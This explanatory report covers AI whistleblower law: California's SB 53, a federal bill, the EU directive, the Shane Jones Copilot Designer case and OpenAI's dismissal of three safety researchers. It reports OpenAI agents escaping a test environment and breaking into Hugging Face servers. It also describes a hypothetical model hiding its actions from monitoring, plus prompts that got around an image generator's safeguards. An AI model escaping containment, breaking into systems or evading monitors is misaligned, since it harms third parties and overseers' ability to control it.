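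Sayidali and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them from being fired.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

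Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. The news site Vox exposed these agreements in May 2024. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

The press coverage almost certainly caused this change, which came within days and addressed exactly what Vox had exposed. The change also helped former employees who had never complained. They could now criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret, which limited the evidence they could reveal.

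In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

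- not to use agreements or threats to equity to stop people criticising the company over risks
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter's signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The lack of detail limited what readers could conclude about OpenAI's models, though people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly publish much evidence. The signatories were also mainly asking for better channels for raising concerns, and they didn't need a list of incidents to make that case.

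The letter's effects are harder to trace than those of the Vox story. No major developer appears to have accepted all four commitments. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and politicians later proposed laws that addressed the signatories' main complaint. The letter probably helped, but the California legislature was already considering a bill with whistleblower protections, SB 1047, when the letter was published. The governor later vetoed that bill.

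### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, California's second attempt, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, the legal research group LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. The number has probably grown as companies have trained bigger models.

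**Who is covered.** The act gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

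LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights, or only the few people who assess catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible for protection.

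**What they can report.** A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

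- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people in 200 separate conversations, the deaths would not come from one incident, and giving bad medical advice is not on the list. LawAI adds that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a risk of significant harm to one person.

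The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection. But few people can judge whether an unfamiliar fault might kill 40 people or 60. SB 53 doesn't let employees reveal trade secrets to the public, so there is less reason for a high threshold.

Employees can also report violations of the law, which is often easier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of these rules. For example, an employee who knows that a large developer skipped a test promised in its framework can report it without estimating how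 many people might die.

**Who may receive the report.** A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Reports of legal violations can go to any government agency. SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who tells a journalist or the public, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

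Large developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Developers must give the employee who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must also share reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses.

The board therefore can't easily claim that it never heard about a problem, the way senior Australian officials could over Robodebt. The channel is less reliable at keeping employees anonymous. If a report describes a test that only three people ran, the company can probably guess who wrote it, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly forbids the company from finding out. An employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel but needs "reasonable cause" to sue over retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore be identified and lose their job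 without having a claim under SB 53.

An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden matters a great deal because companies nearly always give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a colleague and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

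A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The state's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's reporting rules. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue, so the threat of a lawsuit is the main deterrent.

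### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose a new model at a large developer hides its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary internal use, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Three people know about it: an evaluator on the safety team, a billing software engineer who heard about it in a meeting, and a contractor the company hired to look for faults.

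| | Safety evaluator | Billing engineer | Contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| Reports a violation of SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Anonymous internal channel | Company must provide it | Company may refuse access | Company may refuse access |

The evaluator can go straight to the Attorney General, but the engineer has to wait until she has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. Missing the 15-day deadline for reporting the incident would be one example. If she raises the danger with her manager before then, SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, even though she has told nobody outside the company. LawAI points out that the deadline also gives developers a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody reports the company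 by mistake.

A contractor who finds a fault has no protection, unless a court decides that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract is really an employee. This is the hardest gap to defend. LawAI notes that developers often hire contractors to test models for dangers, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find them. It also doesn't protect outside evaluation firms, which a developer can punish by ending their access.

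Even a fully protected report may achieve little. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Either office can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. However, AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, which shows he is willing to act against a large developer. Nothing so far connects that lawsuit to an insider's report.

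### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees across the country who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and a billing engineer would have the same protection as an evaluator. Companies could not force employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration.

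In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also protect contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to go further, considered it the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It had not become law when they wrote in August.

Other federal proposals could weaken California's SB 53, which gives way to federal law where the two conflict. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them. Most employees would be better off if Congress replaced SB 53 with Grassley's rules, but if it overrode SB 53 without replacing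 its protections, the evaluator would have only the protections available in 2024.

### The EU's reporting tool and its whistleblower directive

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

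The tool gives people somewhere to send a report, but protection from retaliation comes from a separate law, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the act, but only from 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, the directive protected someone who reported such a breach only if the conduct also broke rules it already covered, such as those on product safety or data protection.

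The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would be useful in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive protects people who go public if they have reported a problem to the authorities and received no adequate response, or if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. The contractor in the example would be protected, as would an evaluator who went to a newspaper in an emergency.

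The directive covers only breaches of EU law, not all dangers. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a developer that ignored a serious danger might well be breaking the law. The directive's geographical reach is a bigger limitation. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but will have trouble using a European directive against a Californian employer who fires her for it.

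### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator in his spare time in late 2023. The product, later called Copilot Designer, used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones found what he considered a way around its safeguards and reported it to Microsoft, which told him to contact OpenAI.

When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn in December asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the Attorney General of Washington State. OpenAI then said that it had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

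On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board. He said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. He also wanted Microsoft to warn users and to change the app's age rating, which marked it as suitable for everyone. CNBC published his findings the same day. The phrase "pro-choice" had produced pictures of demons and violence, and "car accident" had produced sexualised images of women beside wrecked cars. Jones had also generated images of teenagers with assault rifles.

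Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several prompts from CNBC's story, including "pro choice", and had begun warning users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. The prompt "car accident" still produced violent images. Microsoft did not withdraw the product, and there is no sign that the FTC acted on the letter.

The news coverage probably caused the new blocks. Microsoft had known about Jones's concerns for three months, but it blocked phrases quoted in CNBC's report within two days of publication. Jones also wrote to the FTC on the day of the report, so fear of a regulator may have contributed. Blocking particular phrases deals with the examples without changing the model that produced them, much as Meta restored individual copies of the Colombian cartoon without removing it from the image bank.

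A law like SB 53 would have done little for Jones, because violent and sexual pictures fall far below its threshold for catastrophic risk and he did not work on the product's safety. The broader federal bill would help him only if he could show a substantial and specific danger to the public, and some of his examples might not qualify. Whistleblower law for AI focuses on catastrophes, so an employee who reports an ordinary harmful product still depends largely on consumer law and journalists.

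### The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or for speaking out. It gave no details (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

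The researchers had published their own account a day earlier, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and gave him no further explanation. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

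On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their letter, which draws on earlier press reports. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with another outside contact, Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

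The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have broken a communication rule even if they revealed no secrets, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more strictly because it disliked what they were saying. OpenAI also had reasons to worry about security, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The dispute is harder to settle because the best evidence for either side may have been lost with the disappearing messages.

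SB 53 might not protect the three researchers even if their account is accurate, because METR and Greenblatt are not among the people to whom a covered employee may report a danger. A safe harbour for outside testers would not help either, because it would protect the tester, not the employee who talks to one. They would have a stronger claim if they had also raised a catastrophic risk or a violation with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them over the messages alone.

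The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November but, as members of the minority party, could not force OpenAI to answer.

Their letter also describes a case that may be more important. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers say two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

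OpenAI later provided some evidence that better monitoring would have mattered. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Monitors are easier to build after studying the incident they are meant to catch, so the original warning might not have led to ones this effective. But the two employees had identified a real weakness, and OpenAI seems to have corrected it only after its agents had broken into another company.

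The dismissed researchers had also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations, including METR (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the promise on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the researchers can't be credited with it, but their letter may have made it more awkward to drop.

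Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. The pilot's rules on discussions with employees could matter a great deal after October, because staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over outside conversations may want written permission before speaking to METR.

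A researcher's resignation from Anthropic over fears that AI was getting out of control may have influenced Congress more than either of these cases. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the resignation largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. In Hirschman's terms, the resignation was both exit and voice, and someone who has already left can't be fired for speaking. It is hard to say how much the resignation added, because Semafor relied on unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, and the Hugging Face break-in had also drawn attention to the subject.

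### Company policies and missing numbers

OpenAI's 2024 policy on raising concerns offers employees an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises their right to go to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The others included Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

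Anthropic published part of its approach to whistleblowing in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version commits the company to an anonymous process for reporting breaches of the policy. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

A published policy lets employees compare what a company promised with what it did, but it doesn't show whether the hotline works. No frontier developer appears to publish how many concerns its staff raise, how many it finds justified, or what it changes in response, so outsiders can't calculate how often staff use these channels or how often a concern changes a decision.

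Confidentiality makes the gap hard to fill from other sources, and it also makes the cases that do become public unrepresentative. For example, a developer might receive 50 internal reports in a year, fix the problem in 30 cases, find that the employee was mistaken in 15, and wrongly ignore five. If two of those five employees go to the press, the public hears about two failures and none of the 30 successes. At a worse company, staff might be too frightened to report anything, and the public would hear nothing. The cases of Jones and the OpenAI employees show that internal channels can fail, but not how often they do.

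From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports received from covered employees. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The summary doesn't have to include reports that stay inside a company or reports from employees the law doesn't cover, such as a billing engineer. The Attorney General also doesn't have to state how many reports were justified or led to a change.

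The total number of reports would be easy to misread on its own. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for information about financial wrongdoing, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than half of them. An increase in reports about AI companies could also mean that the companies had become more dangerous or that their employees had become less afraid to report.

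Figures on what happened after each report would be more useful. The Attorney General could publish the number of people entitled to report, the share of reports investigators found justified, and how often the company then changed a model, delayed a launch or did nothing. The number of people who left the company within a year of reporting would give a rough measure of retaliation, especially if compared with normal turnover among similar staff.

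California could also compare the critical safety incidents that developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services with those that employees may report to the Attorney General. If employees described ten incidents in a year and the companies had reported only six of them, the state would have good evidence of underreporting without naming anyone.

There are so few large developers that even anonymous statistics could expose a whistleblower. If the Attorney General disclosed a single report about biological weapons, the company might know which employee wrote it. The state could reduce this risk by combining figures from several companies and years, but the public would then wait longer to learn whether anyone had acted on the reports.
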